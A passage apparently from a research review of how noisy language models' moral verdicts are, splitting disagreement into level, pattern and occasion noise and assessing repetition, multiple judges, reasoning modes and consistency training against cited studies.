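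Part of what looks like unstable moral judgment thus comes from the answer format. Models' ratings, their answers to balanced yes/no questions and the decisions they stated in their own words all ordered the dilemmas in much the same way, which supports this reading. In the typical configuration, the stated decisions had a correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 with both the ratings and the stance *z* from the balanced yes/no questions.

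Even with the right format, some verdicts are unstable. Luna's average stance on one version of a ransom dilemma was +0.05, with a scatter of 0.22, so two equivalent rating questions could easily produce opposite verdicts. On the Robin Hood dilemma, its stance was −0.93, with a scatter of 0.09, and no reasonable change of format would reverse that.

In a noise audit, the main danger is mistaking the effect of a question's form for a difference in severity. Suppose two models are evenly balanced between breaking a rule and keeping it, but one has no pull toward either answer and the other has Sonnet's pull toward "no" (−0.91). Asked whether they approve of breaking the rule, the first answers "yes" half the time and the second about 5% of the time, so the second appears far stricter. Asked whether they oppose breaking it, the second answers "no" about 95% of the time and appears far more lenient.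 Either way, the researcher would record a large amount of level noise. Because the pull is strongest on close cases, and different cases are close for different models, some of its effect would also be counted as pattern noise. Asking every question in both directions and averaging the verdicts removes the effect of the pull and leaves the differences in stance.

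## Stable differences between models: overall severity and reactions to particular cases

Two models can still give different verdicts on the same quarrel after a researcher balances the wording of the question and averages over many runs. One may be harsher with everyone, or both may be equally harsh on average but blame different people.

### What a severe model is severe about

Measuring level noise requires a scale that runs from lenient to severe, such as years in prison. Moral verdicts have at least three candidate scales: how readily a model blames the narrator, how much conduct it rates as acceptable, and how often it prefers the better outcome to the moral rule. A model can score high on one and low on another. A model that prefers better outcomes might seem permissive when it approves of killing a gang leader to save his hostages, but harsh when it condemns a bystander who let the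 hostages die rather than break a rule.

The stance that Huang calculates from ratings measures only the third of these. It is the difference between two ratings, so a model that rates both courses as 90% acceptable and one that rates both as 10% acceptable each have a stance of zero, although the first is far more permissive.

Severity also depends on what the researcher asks. In the kidney scenarios, Hosseini and colleagues found that models rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 for people. Models with and without reasoning gave similar ratings. They differed more on whether the patient was responsible for the disease, and most on whether he was responsible for missing the transplant, where the models without reasoning were more lenient. Both groups were more lenient than people when asked whether he was at *fault* for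 missing it. A researcher who asked only about the behaviour would have found hardly any level noise between the two groups.

A difference in level changes only the verdicts near the threshold. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5's stances on Huang's 18 main dilemmas range from −0.87 (keep the rule) to +0.64 (break it). If every stance fell by 0.1, its verdict would change on three dilemmas, where its stances are +0.01, +0.04 and +0.06. A fall of 0.2 would change six verdicts. Its verdict on the Robin Hood dilemma, at −0.87, would stay the same even if every stance rose by 0.8. So using an app with a stricter model may change the verdict a person gets in a close case, but usually not in a clear one.

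### Checking that a reaction is stable

Suppose Model B rates an unpaid loan one point more harshly than its general severity predicts. This counts as pattern noise only if it happens again. To find out, a researcher can repeat the audit on the same models and cases, with fresh runs and different wordings, and calculate each model's deviations separately for each audit. If Model B is again a point harsher than predicted on the loan, the reaction is stable. If it is a point milder than predicted, the first result came from chance or from the wording.

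To check the whole table in the same way, the researcher multiplies each deviation in the first audit by the matching deviation in the second and averages the products, with the usual adjustment for degrees of freedom. Chance errors in the two audits are unrelated, so their products tend to cancel out, and the average estimates pattern noise squared.

Differences in level should also be checked with a second scoring method. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models for use in German public administration. One test measured how favourably each model wrote about values in the German constitution, such as freedom and equality. They scored the texts once with a language model and once with a purpose-trained classifier. Qwen3 30B's score was among the highest with the language model (0.978) but among the lowest with the classifier (0.606). SauerkrautLM Mixtral was near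 the top on both (0.969 and 0.896). Of these two results, only SauerkrautLM Mixtral's is good evidence of a stable difference from the other models.

### Agreement on everyday quarrels

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Most models chose the action that common sense favours in clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some models had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and the commercial ones tended to agree with each other. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) also reports that seven later models generally converged on ethical decisions, though they differed in which moral considerations they put first.

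The Reddit quarrels produced much more disagreement. van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the verdicts of their four models in pairs. The pairs agreed on between 63.4% and 77.3% of cases, with an average of 70.8%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.322 to 0.621. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The chance rate depends on how often each model uses each verdict. Suppose two models both blame the other person in 60% of cases, the narrator in 30% and everyone in 10%. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the time. If they agree on 70% of cases, kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.44. Qwen had the lowest kappas, between 0.322 and 0.435 with the other three models.

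These figures mix all three kinds of noise, since any of them can make two verdicts differ. The repeat runs make it possible to estimate the part that is occasion noise. On a single case, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the first and second model give verdict *k*. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the probabilities that two runs of the first model, or two runs of the second, disagree. The probability that a run of one model disagrees with a run of the other is

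$$D_{12} = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The first term is the disagreement that reruns of the two models would produce anyway. The second is zero if the models have the same probabilities, so it measures their stable difference.

On average, two runs of the same model disagreed on about 5.5% of cases across the four models, while two different models disagreed on 29.2%. Assuming the agreement figures compare single runs, the difference of 23.7 percentage points means that roughly four-fifths of the disagreement between models comes from stable differences. A person who gets conflicting answers from two of these models will therefore usually get conflicting answers if she asks both again.

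The 23.7 points still combine level and pattern noise. Separating them requires each model's own verdict shares, but the published shares pool all four models. Some of the disagreement may not concern severity. Qwen, for example, uses the intermediate verdicts sparingly, which creates disagreements with models that use them freely without making Qwen strict or lenient.

The rewritten posts are some evidence that the disagreement does not depend on the original wording. Across all the edits, average agreement between models rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It rose most, by 3.0 points, when the edit removed the Reddit slang but kept the first person, and fell by 0.8 points when the story was changed to the third person. However, these averages do not show whether the models disagreed about the same posts before and after the edits, which the stability check would need to establish.

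The models' disagreements cluster in particular cases. In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three reasoning models for signs of rechecking, such as weighing another reading of the quarrel. When one model rechecked its conclusion on a case, the others did too 85.2% of the time. Agreement between the models was 81.7% on the cases with little rechecking and 24.6% on those with the most.

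### Ten models on eighteen dilemmas

Huang's data allow a more detailed comparison, because every model rated the same dilemmas under many equivalent question forms. The models largely agreed on the order of the dilemmas. Across pairs of configurations, the median squared correlation between stances was 0.70, or a correlation of about 0.84. Correlation does not measure differences in level, or whether a model uses the whole scale or stays near the middle. The median also slightly overstates agreement between different models, since 19 of the 253 pairs are two reasoning settings of the same model.

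Huang does not split these differences into level and pattern noise, but the published stances are enough to calculate the split. The table below applies the plain split from the worked example to the ten models, each in its configuration with the most reasoning.

| | All ten models | Without Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise² | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Pattern noise² | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Level noise² as a share of the two | 36% | 22% |

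In both versions, pattern noise is larger than level noise, where "level" means a model's general preference for the better outcome over the rule. The variance between the dilemmas is 0.17, about twice the variance between all ten models, so these models mostly respond to the dilemmas in similar ways.

The scatter between equivalent question forms is too small to explain the pattern noise. Its typical standard deviation is 0.14, and averaging each stance over 12 pairs of forms reduces the error to about 0.04 if the forms vary independently. An error of that size would account for about 3% of the squared pattern noise in the ten-model column.

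Leaving out Gemini 3 Flash reduces level noise squared by two-thirds. Its average stance is +0.55, against +0.07 for the other nine models, and it leans towards the better outcome in 17 of the 18 dilemmas. The gap between its stance and theirs varies widely, whereas a stronger general preference for good outcomes alone would produce a gap of about 0.48 on every dilemma. On the Rwanda dilemma its stance is +0.99 and theirs averages −0.61, a gap of 1.6. On Robin Hood it is the strictest of the ten, at −0.98, and on two dilemmas about medicine it is slightly below the average of the rest.

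Huang checked whether this divergence came from misreading the scale. Gemini 3 Flash rated the disputed actions as acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable". It also chose those actions when it answered in its own words, and argued for them before rating them. Huang read only about 20 raw answers, on the three most divergent dilemmas, but the ratings were also steady, varying by only 0.01 between question forms on the Rwanda dilemma. This is the clearest case of stable pattern noise in these studies of moral verdicts.

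A gap between two models' average stances can also come mostly from their reactions to one subject. GPT-5.4-mini is more willing to break rules on average, with a stance of +0.32 compared with GPT-5.5's +0.14, but two-thirds of that gap comes from two versions of a dilemma about an endowment. These are the only two of the 18 cases on which the models lean in opposite directions. Because GPT-5.4-mini favours breaking the rule in both, the method of counting one-sided verdicts would classify the whole disagreement as level noise. It is more plausible, given the cases, that the models differ about endowments.

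All ten models lean the same way on seven dilemmas. On three more, only Gemini 3 Flash leans the other way. On the remaining eight, the other nine models also split, and most stances are fairly close to zero.

The split excludes the two veterinary dilemmas, which some models refused to rate. The GPT models and Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave usable ratings for these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 never did, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than half of its attempts. Refusal is also a reaction to particular cases that differs between models, and a table restricted to the cases that every model answered leaves out this difference.

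Huang warns that different models' stances may not share units. If one model uses the ends of the scale more often than another, the plain split will record some pattern noise even when both rank the dilemmas in the same order. Ten models are also too few to estimate level noise in general, as the effect of removing one of them shows.

None of these studies of moral verdicts reports a full split into level, pattern and occasion noise, but Huang's figures allow a rough split for ratings. Reruns account for about a tenth of the variance between question forms in the typical configuration, or about 0.002. If that figure refers to averages over the four or five repeats of each form, the squared occasion noise for a single run is about 0.01. On these dilemmas, pattern noise is therefore the largest (0.054), followed by level noise (0.030), variation between question forms (0.02) and occasion noise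 (at most about 0.01). The last two figures are medians over all 23 configurations, so only the order of the four is at all reliable, and it may not hold for yes/no verdicts or for other cases.

### Judging tasks outside morality

Dalerci and colleagues compared how much marks vary between models with how much they vary within one model. Their benchmark uses a language model to mark other models' work, for example by judging whether a summary or answer is faithful to its source. They had GPT-4o Mini mark 200 items per task ten times each, and then had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each mark 200 items.

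When GPT-4o Mini scored the same item repeatedly on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the task. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, roughly two to four times as large. Dalerci and colleagues call this two-to-four-fold difference a ratio of variances, but the variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17. If the other two judges are as consistent as GPT-4o Mini, which nobody tested, stable differences make up 82% to 94% of the variance between the judges' scores.

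Some of the disagreement between the judges was level noise. On faithfulness, Mistral's average score was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823, and GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest of the three scores on 90% of the items. But the judges also differed about which answers were more faithful. If they had differed only in level, they would have ranked the items in the same order, but the average rank correlation between them was just 0.55. That was barely higher than their agreement on the scores themselves (0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

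Dalerci and colleagues read the items with the largest disagreements and found that the models applied different standards. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. GPT-4o Mini is therefore stricter, but only on answers that depend on an inference, so the difference produces both level and pattern noise. A model that blames people only for harm they explicitly intended would differ in the same way from one that infers intentions from conduct.

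The judges agreed more when the task left less room for interpretation. Their alpha for factual correctness was 0.68 on short answers to questions and 0.55 on summaries. Moral quarrels are probably closer to the summaries, since a narrator's account usually leaves the reader to infer motives and background.

### Possible causes

Neuman and colleagues assume that all large models learn from much the same web text, and that differences in their ethics come from the later training that each company adds. This is plausible, but companies disclose little about their training data. Cheung and colleagues compared one Llama model with and without chatbot training, and their results suggest that later training can shift moral answers. But they tested only two biases in one family of models, so their comparison can't explain why one company's model blames people whom another company's model clears.

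Huang's results are evidence against explaining these reactions by developer alone, because models from the same developer can react differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both come from Google, but the squared correlation between their stances is only 0.16. Gemini 3 Flash has a higher squared correlation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at every tested setting (0.29 to 0.36). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, both from OpenAI, take opposite sides on the endowment dilemma.

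Text that surrounds the request is one possible cause. Huang first tested Gemini 3 Flash through client software that added its own context, and discarded the results because the model's stances differed by 0.335 on average from those it gave to direct requests. That is larger than the typical pattern deviation between models (0.23). In the final data, both Gemini models received a one-line standing instruction that the other models did not, but this can't by itself explain Gemini 3 Flash's divergence, because Flash-Lite received the same line.

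Dalerci and colleagues found some differences by region. When a language model did the scoring, the median score for writing favourably about freedom was 0.83 for European models and 0.67 for Chinese ones. They suggest that training data or later training may be responsible, but say this needs more evidence. The models also differ in size and age, and the scoring method affects how they compare. Small models scored lowest when the language model did the scoring, but highest on most values when the classifier did.

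Some companies also train their models on written principles. Neuman and colleagues mention Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but describing a method does not show how it affects particular verdicts. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to train copies of the same model on different principles, with everything else fixed, and audit them on the same cases.

### Agreement and shared errors

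If models learn from similar texts and feedback, they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each give the right verdict on 80% of a set of yes/no cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make the same errors, they agree on 100%, but each is still wrong on 20%. To someone who can see only the verdicts, models that share their errors look far more trustworthy than models whose errors are independent, even though both are equally accurate.

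In subjects with an answer key, researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Moral cases seldom have a key that everyone accepts, so researchers can usually only look for cases where the models agree with each other and disagree with some other group of judges.

In the kidney scenarios used by Hosseini and colleagues, most people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, but the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random and endorsed the view that allocating it by behaviour would be unfair. An audit of these models would find little noise on this question because they agree with each other. The models could be right, since many people hold that past conduct should not affect medical care. But if they are wrong, they share the error, and asking several of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

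Huang's stances also resemble each other more than they resemble human choices. The median squared correlation was 0.70 between configurations and 0.49 with human choice rates. We would expect this if the models share influences that people do not. But the human figures come from yes/no choices and the models' from ratings, which could lower the correlation between them. The models may also have been trained on published discussions of these well-known dilemmas, which would make them agree more on these cases than on a new quarrel.

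Sometimes the overlap is more direct. Neuman and colleagues compared seven systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Perplexity, a search service that drew on models from those three companies and its own. If Perplexity agrees with one of the other models, the two verdicts may come from closely related models. Similarly, if the woman who quarrelled with her sister gets matching answers from three apps, those answers may not be independent.

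## What repetition, more models, reasoning and training reduce

The woman who quarrelled with her sister could ask one model her question many times, ask many models, or turn on a model's reasoning mode. Developers can also train a model to answer more consistently. These remedies reduce different kinds of noise, but they can make a verdict much steadier without bringing it closer to the right one.

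### Averaging over runs and models

Suppose she asks *m* models to rate her conduct, *r* times each, and averages the ratings. The variance of her average is

$$\frac{\text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2}{m} + \frac{\text{occasion noise}^2}{m \times r}$$

The number of runs appears only in the second term. All runs of one model share its general severity and its stable reaction to her case, so extra runs do not reduce the effect of either. Adding a model reduces both terms because each model has its own severity and reaction.

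The corrected estimates in the three-model example were 0.667 for level noise squared, 0.333 for pattern noise squared and 2.0 for occasion noise squared. They give these results:

| Requests | Level and pattern | Occasion | Variance of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, once | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| One model, five times | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| One model, without limit | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
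| Three models, once each | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three models, five times each | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0.68 |

Sending one request to each of three models reduces noise as much as sending unlimited requests to one model, even though occasion noise is the largest component in this example. If she can make only a fixed number of requests, she should send each one to a different model, since the second term is the same however she divides them.

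Repetition helps even less when occasion noise is small. On the rough split of Huang's ratings, rerunning one model without limit would lower the variance by about a tenth, from 0.094 to 0.084, while asking a second model once would halve the original variance.

The formula assumes that the models are independent draws from a large population. Models from the same developer may not be. Anand had five open-weight models judge identical material and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. If the stable deviations of the models on a panel have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the first term becomes

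$$\frac{(\text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2)\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)}{m}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the three models in the example would leave 0.667 of level and pattern noise instead of 0.333. Adding more similar models could not reduce the remaining share below 0.5.

All these figures measure scatter around the models' average. If that average is two points too harsh on her, the average squared error is the variance plus 4, which is 7.0 for one model asked once and 4.467 for three models asked five times each. The variance falls by 84%, but the average squared error falls by only 36%, and adding more models and runs can't bring it below 4.

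### How many runs are enough

The useful number of runs depends on what someone wants to tell apart. *The Dice Roll Method*, which concerns the brands that models recommend, calculates the reliability of an average over *n* runs as

$$G = \frac{\text{variance between questions}}{\text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between runs}/n}$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 therefore takes *n* = 4 × (variance between runs / variance between questions) runs. Across 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough, and five runs gave a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave only 0.27. The formula gives about 54 runs to reach 0.8 in that case, but the 95% interval around 0.27 runs from 0 to 0.52, so the data are too imprecise to support any particular number.

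Moral cases should behave similarly. One or two runs may be enough to show that a model rates theft as worse than forgetting a birthday, but it could take dozens to distinguish its ratings of two accounts of the same quarrel.

The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 15 for a reliability of 0.81. The corrected version withdraws those numbers because they came from synthetic data, and instead recommends a small pilot to estimate the two variances. Its predictions held in 37 of 39 comparisons on three independent datasets, though its author is affiliated with a company whose commercial product includes the protocol.

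Repetition also has a limit when the aim is to measure a model's average performance over many cases. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little for repetition to average out. For the typical model, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval around its score by 14%, and for the most variable model by 23%. The remaining uncertainty came from the choice of problems, and only more problems could reduce it. (The models ran at a temperature of 0.3. At a higher temperature, repetition would probably have helped more.)

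Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs of each problem, to estimate the variation between runs. Whether more are worthwhile depends on cost. With their figures, five runs per problem are optimal if preparing and checking a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. A researcher who writes moral cases by hand and checks that each rewording preserves the facts may well face a similar ratio.

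### Majority votes

Most people who ask about a quarrel want a verdict, which they can't average but can put to a vote. If a model gives its usual verdict in a fixed share of runs, the chance that a majority of runs will agree with it is:

| Share of runs with the usual verdict | One run | Three runs | Eleven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 84.4% | 96.6% |
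| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

If a model gives its usual verdict in 60% of runs, it takes about 65 runs to identify that verdict with 95% confidence. On a case this close, the split is more informative than the majority verdict. Someone who sees that six out of ten answers blamed her can tell that the model's verdict is unstable, which she couldn't tell from the majority verdict alone.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many runs a majority vote needs on real tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, making each choice 50 times at temperature 1. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three runs was enough to reach 90% agreement, and a vote of eleven was enough to reach 95%.

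These averages combine two different groups of questions. On the 14 questions where fewer than 10% of runs departed from the majority, one run was enough to reach 90% and three to reach 95%. On the other 15 questions, a vote needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs did not reach 95%. (The abstract mistakenly gives 15 runs as the number needed for 95%.) Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, so these questions were harder than many real comparisons. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between runs, so part of the disagreement probably reflects a preference for the first or second position.

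Only two of the questions concerned ethics, too few to support a conclusion about moral verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent on both, while an average of 27% of GPT-4.1-mini's runs differed from the majority answer.

Even with majority voting over 50 runs each, the two models chose differently on 7 of the 29 questions. Changing the wording of the instructions changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 tests. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. However, a lower temperature can hide how evenly a model is divided.

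Another idea, which takes less compute, is to ask for several estimates in one answer and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this on questions about probability and quantity. One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher, then asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. A model answered 2% when asked directly, and when asked for five weighted estimates it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

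In the main experiment, 11 of 45 preregistered tests confirmed the predicted direction. Only one of these effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about, and it was an increase in error. When a model gives five estimates in one answer, it writes each one with the earlier ones in view, so they are not equivalent to five separate runs, and their average is weak evidence of what the model would have answered in a fresh conversation.

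### Adding judges

In studies that measured it, adding judges has mostly helped more than adding runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses to hazardous prompts were safe. Each model judged every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. Disagreement between the models about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and instruction wording for about 4%.

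Running three judges once on each of three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with running one judge once on one wording, but it would take nine times as many runs. Running the three judges eight times on each of the five wordings would cut it by only another 3%, and would take 120 times as many runs as the single-judge design.

The 43.9% share is a rough figure. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so nearly all the disagreement came from a few borderline responses, and a statistical model for yes/no data put the share at 87%. Some of the share may also be level noise, as is usual with yes/no verdicts, but rerunning the same judge would not remove it in either case.

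Anand reached a similar result for benchmarks marked by a language model, where a judge's stable preference for particular models is a form of pattern noise. If one judge does all the marking, then as the number of test questions grows, the reliability of the scores approaches

$$\frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance of the judge's preferences}}$$

and cannot rise above it. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions for chatbots, one judge needed 153 questions to match what two judges achieved with 30.

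Changing the task can improve reliability more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score from 0 to 5, the highest possible reliability for one judge rose to 0.986. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair had to appear in both orders. A moral audit could likewise ask which of two actions is worse. That would remove differences in overall severity, but it would not tell the woman whether she was at fault.

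Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose a way to use several judges at no extra cost. They rotate the judges so that each marks an equal share of the answers, rather than having every judge mark every answer. Differences in leniency then cancel out in the overall average. They tested this with five models that both judged and were judged, on 80 two-part questions with five judgments per question. When a single judge did all the marking, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51.3% of simulated trials. With rotation, this fell to 20.0%. When all five judges marked the same answers, with fewer answers per question, it was 27.2%.

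Rotation helps when someone needs an average over many cases, such as an organisation that uses models to sort thousands of complaints. The organisation's overall rate of blame would no longer depend on the severity of one model. But each person who complains would still get a verdict from a single model, with all of that model's level and pattern noise. Zhu and colleagues also point out that they measure success by agreement with the whole panel, so their method doesn't remove errors that all five judges share.

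*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also compares averaged model judgements with human ones. Three language models judged which country each of 50 texts about state institutions favoured. Single combinations of model, wording and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over models and temperatures gave 80% agreement and outperformed 73% of the single combinations.

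Averaging therefore protected against choosing a poor judge by chance, but some single combinations did better, and the average still differed from the human majority on one text in five. The combinations tended to disagree more on the texts they more often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.68 between variance and accuracy. Disagreement among models is thus a reasonable warning of error, even when averaging cannot correct it.

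### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning before the verdict adds random draws, which could increase occasion noise. Reasoning could also reduce this noise if different lines of argument usually lead to the same conclusion.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models 1,200 original and edited Reddit posts under different instruction formats. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Ordinary models changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts between structured formats, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude from this comparison that reasoning does not solve the problem.

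That conclusion is fair, but the comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning helps. The reasoning models were mostly not the same models as the ordinary ones, so other differences could have raised or lowered the rate. The figures for the ordinary models also came only from the 100 unedited posts. Both samples over-represented unstable verdicts, so reasoning models would probably change fewer than 19.4% of their verdicts on an ordinary mix of quarrels.

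Verdicts were less stable when the models' written reasoning rechecked the conclusion. They agreed across formats 76.2% of the time when the reasoning contained no rechecking, but only 37.9% when it contained rechecking in all three formats. Rechecking may not have caused the instability, because models tend to recheck the same difficult posts. Still, when a model weighs a second interpretation, that is evidence that the case is close, not that the verdict is more secure.

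Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, changing only the reasoning setting within each model. Each model answered each scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, or at its minimum for Gemini.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed by reasoning | Same verdict on both paraphrases, off | Same verdict on both paraphrases, on |
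|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last two columns show no evidence that reasoning makes verdicts more robust to rewording. But there was little room for improvement, and the test had only ten pairs. A model that gave different verdicts on a quarter of all paraphrased pairs would still have about a 6% chance of giving the same verdict within all ten.

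Repeated runs were also fairly consistent. The three answers differed on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. Madur compared majority verdicts, so random variation probably does not explain all of the 8% and 9% changes for DeepSeek and Qwen. Turning on reasoning seems to slightly change how these two models judge. Claude's result may be weak evidence about reasoning in general, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two.

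Agreement between the five models hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. Madur also found that, on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with reasoning off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning on.

This is weak evidence that reasoning reduces level or pattern noise. Madur notes that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Scenarios chosen because the models disagreed on them would also tend to show less disagreement the next time, even if reasoning had no effect. The other 79 scenarios started with perfect agreement, so their agreement could only stay the same or fall. It probably fell for some of them, since overall agreement barely changed.

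Reasoning may do more to reduce the effect of irrelevant details about the people involved. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed in features such as a person's nationality, age or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the version in three scenarios with reasoning off and in one with reasoning on. For GPT-5.5 the count fell from two to one, and it did not rise for any model. These numbers are again very small.

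### Training a model to be steadier

Training can change a model's stable reactions as well as its scatter, so in principle it could correct an error that all current models share. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each one conflicted. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the ones it chose. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

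They then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row covers 680 ambiguous dilemmas. The trained model was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered, and it wrote with more confidence, using "must" and "should" much more often. Some of the verdict changes may have been ordinary occasion noise, since the model ran at temperature 0.7 and could have changed its verdict without any reordering.

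*Moral sycophancy* means siding with whoever tells the story. The test presents a conflict from each side in turn, and a sycophantic model supports the narrator both times. In the quarrel between the woman and her sister, it clears whichever of them describes it. A model can have almost no occasion noise and still fail this test, because it can give the same answer every time it reads the same account. Training made the model more decisive but left this tendency almost unchanged.

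Accuracy on the fables fell slightly, but by more than chance would explain (95% interval: 1.5 to 4.8 points). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues regard the fables as their only test with clearly correct answers. But picking out the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading, so the result is limited evidence about how well the model would judge a real quarrel.

A model can become steadier without becoming better because consistency does not depend on which answer it settles on. Suppose a model gives one verdict in 60% of runs and the other in 40% on every close case, and training makes it always give the verdict it previously favoured. Occasion noise falls to zero. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the favoured verdict was right:

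| Cases on which the favoured verdict is right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 30% |

In the first row, the model favoured the right verdict on most cases, but the random draws obscured this. In the last row, the random draws sometimes produced the right verdict when the model favoured the wrong one. A majority vote over many runs has the same effect, because it also replaces a 60 to 40 split with the favoured verdict. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell the three rows apart.

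The training that made the model's moral verdicts less sensitive to order also made its comparisons of ordinary arguments more sensitive to it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated for quality. The share of pairs without a stable preference, because the model either changed its choice when the order changed or explicitly declared a tie, rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% after. On the pairs that the model could settle both before and after training, its agreement with the human ratings stayed at about 82%.

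Putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced order changes even further, to 2.1%, and moral sycophancy to 26.8%. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%, and declared 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. With randomly chosen examples, order changes fell to 4.3%, while moral sycophancy rose slightly to 48.8%.

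## How noisy human moral verdicts are on the same measures

People who don't rely on a model usually rely on another judge, such as a friend, an online forum or their own first reaction. Whether a model's noise is a good reason to avoid it depends partly on how noisy those judges are.

### The same people asked twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people, nearly all British, rate six *sacrificial dilemmas* twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, killing one person would save five others. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

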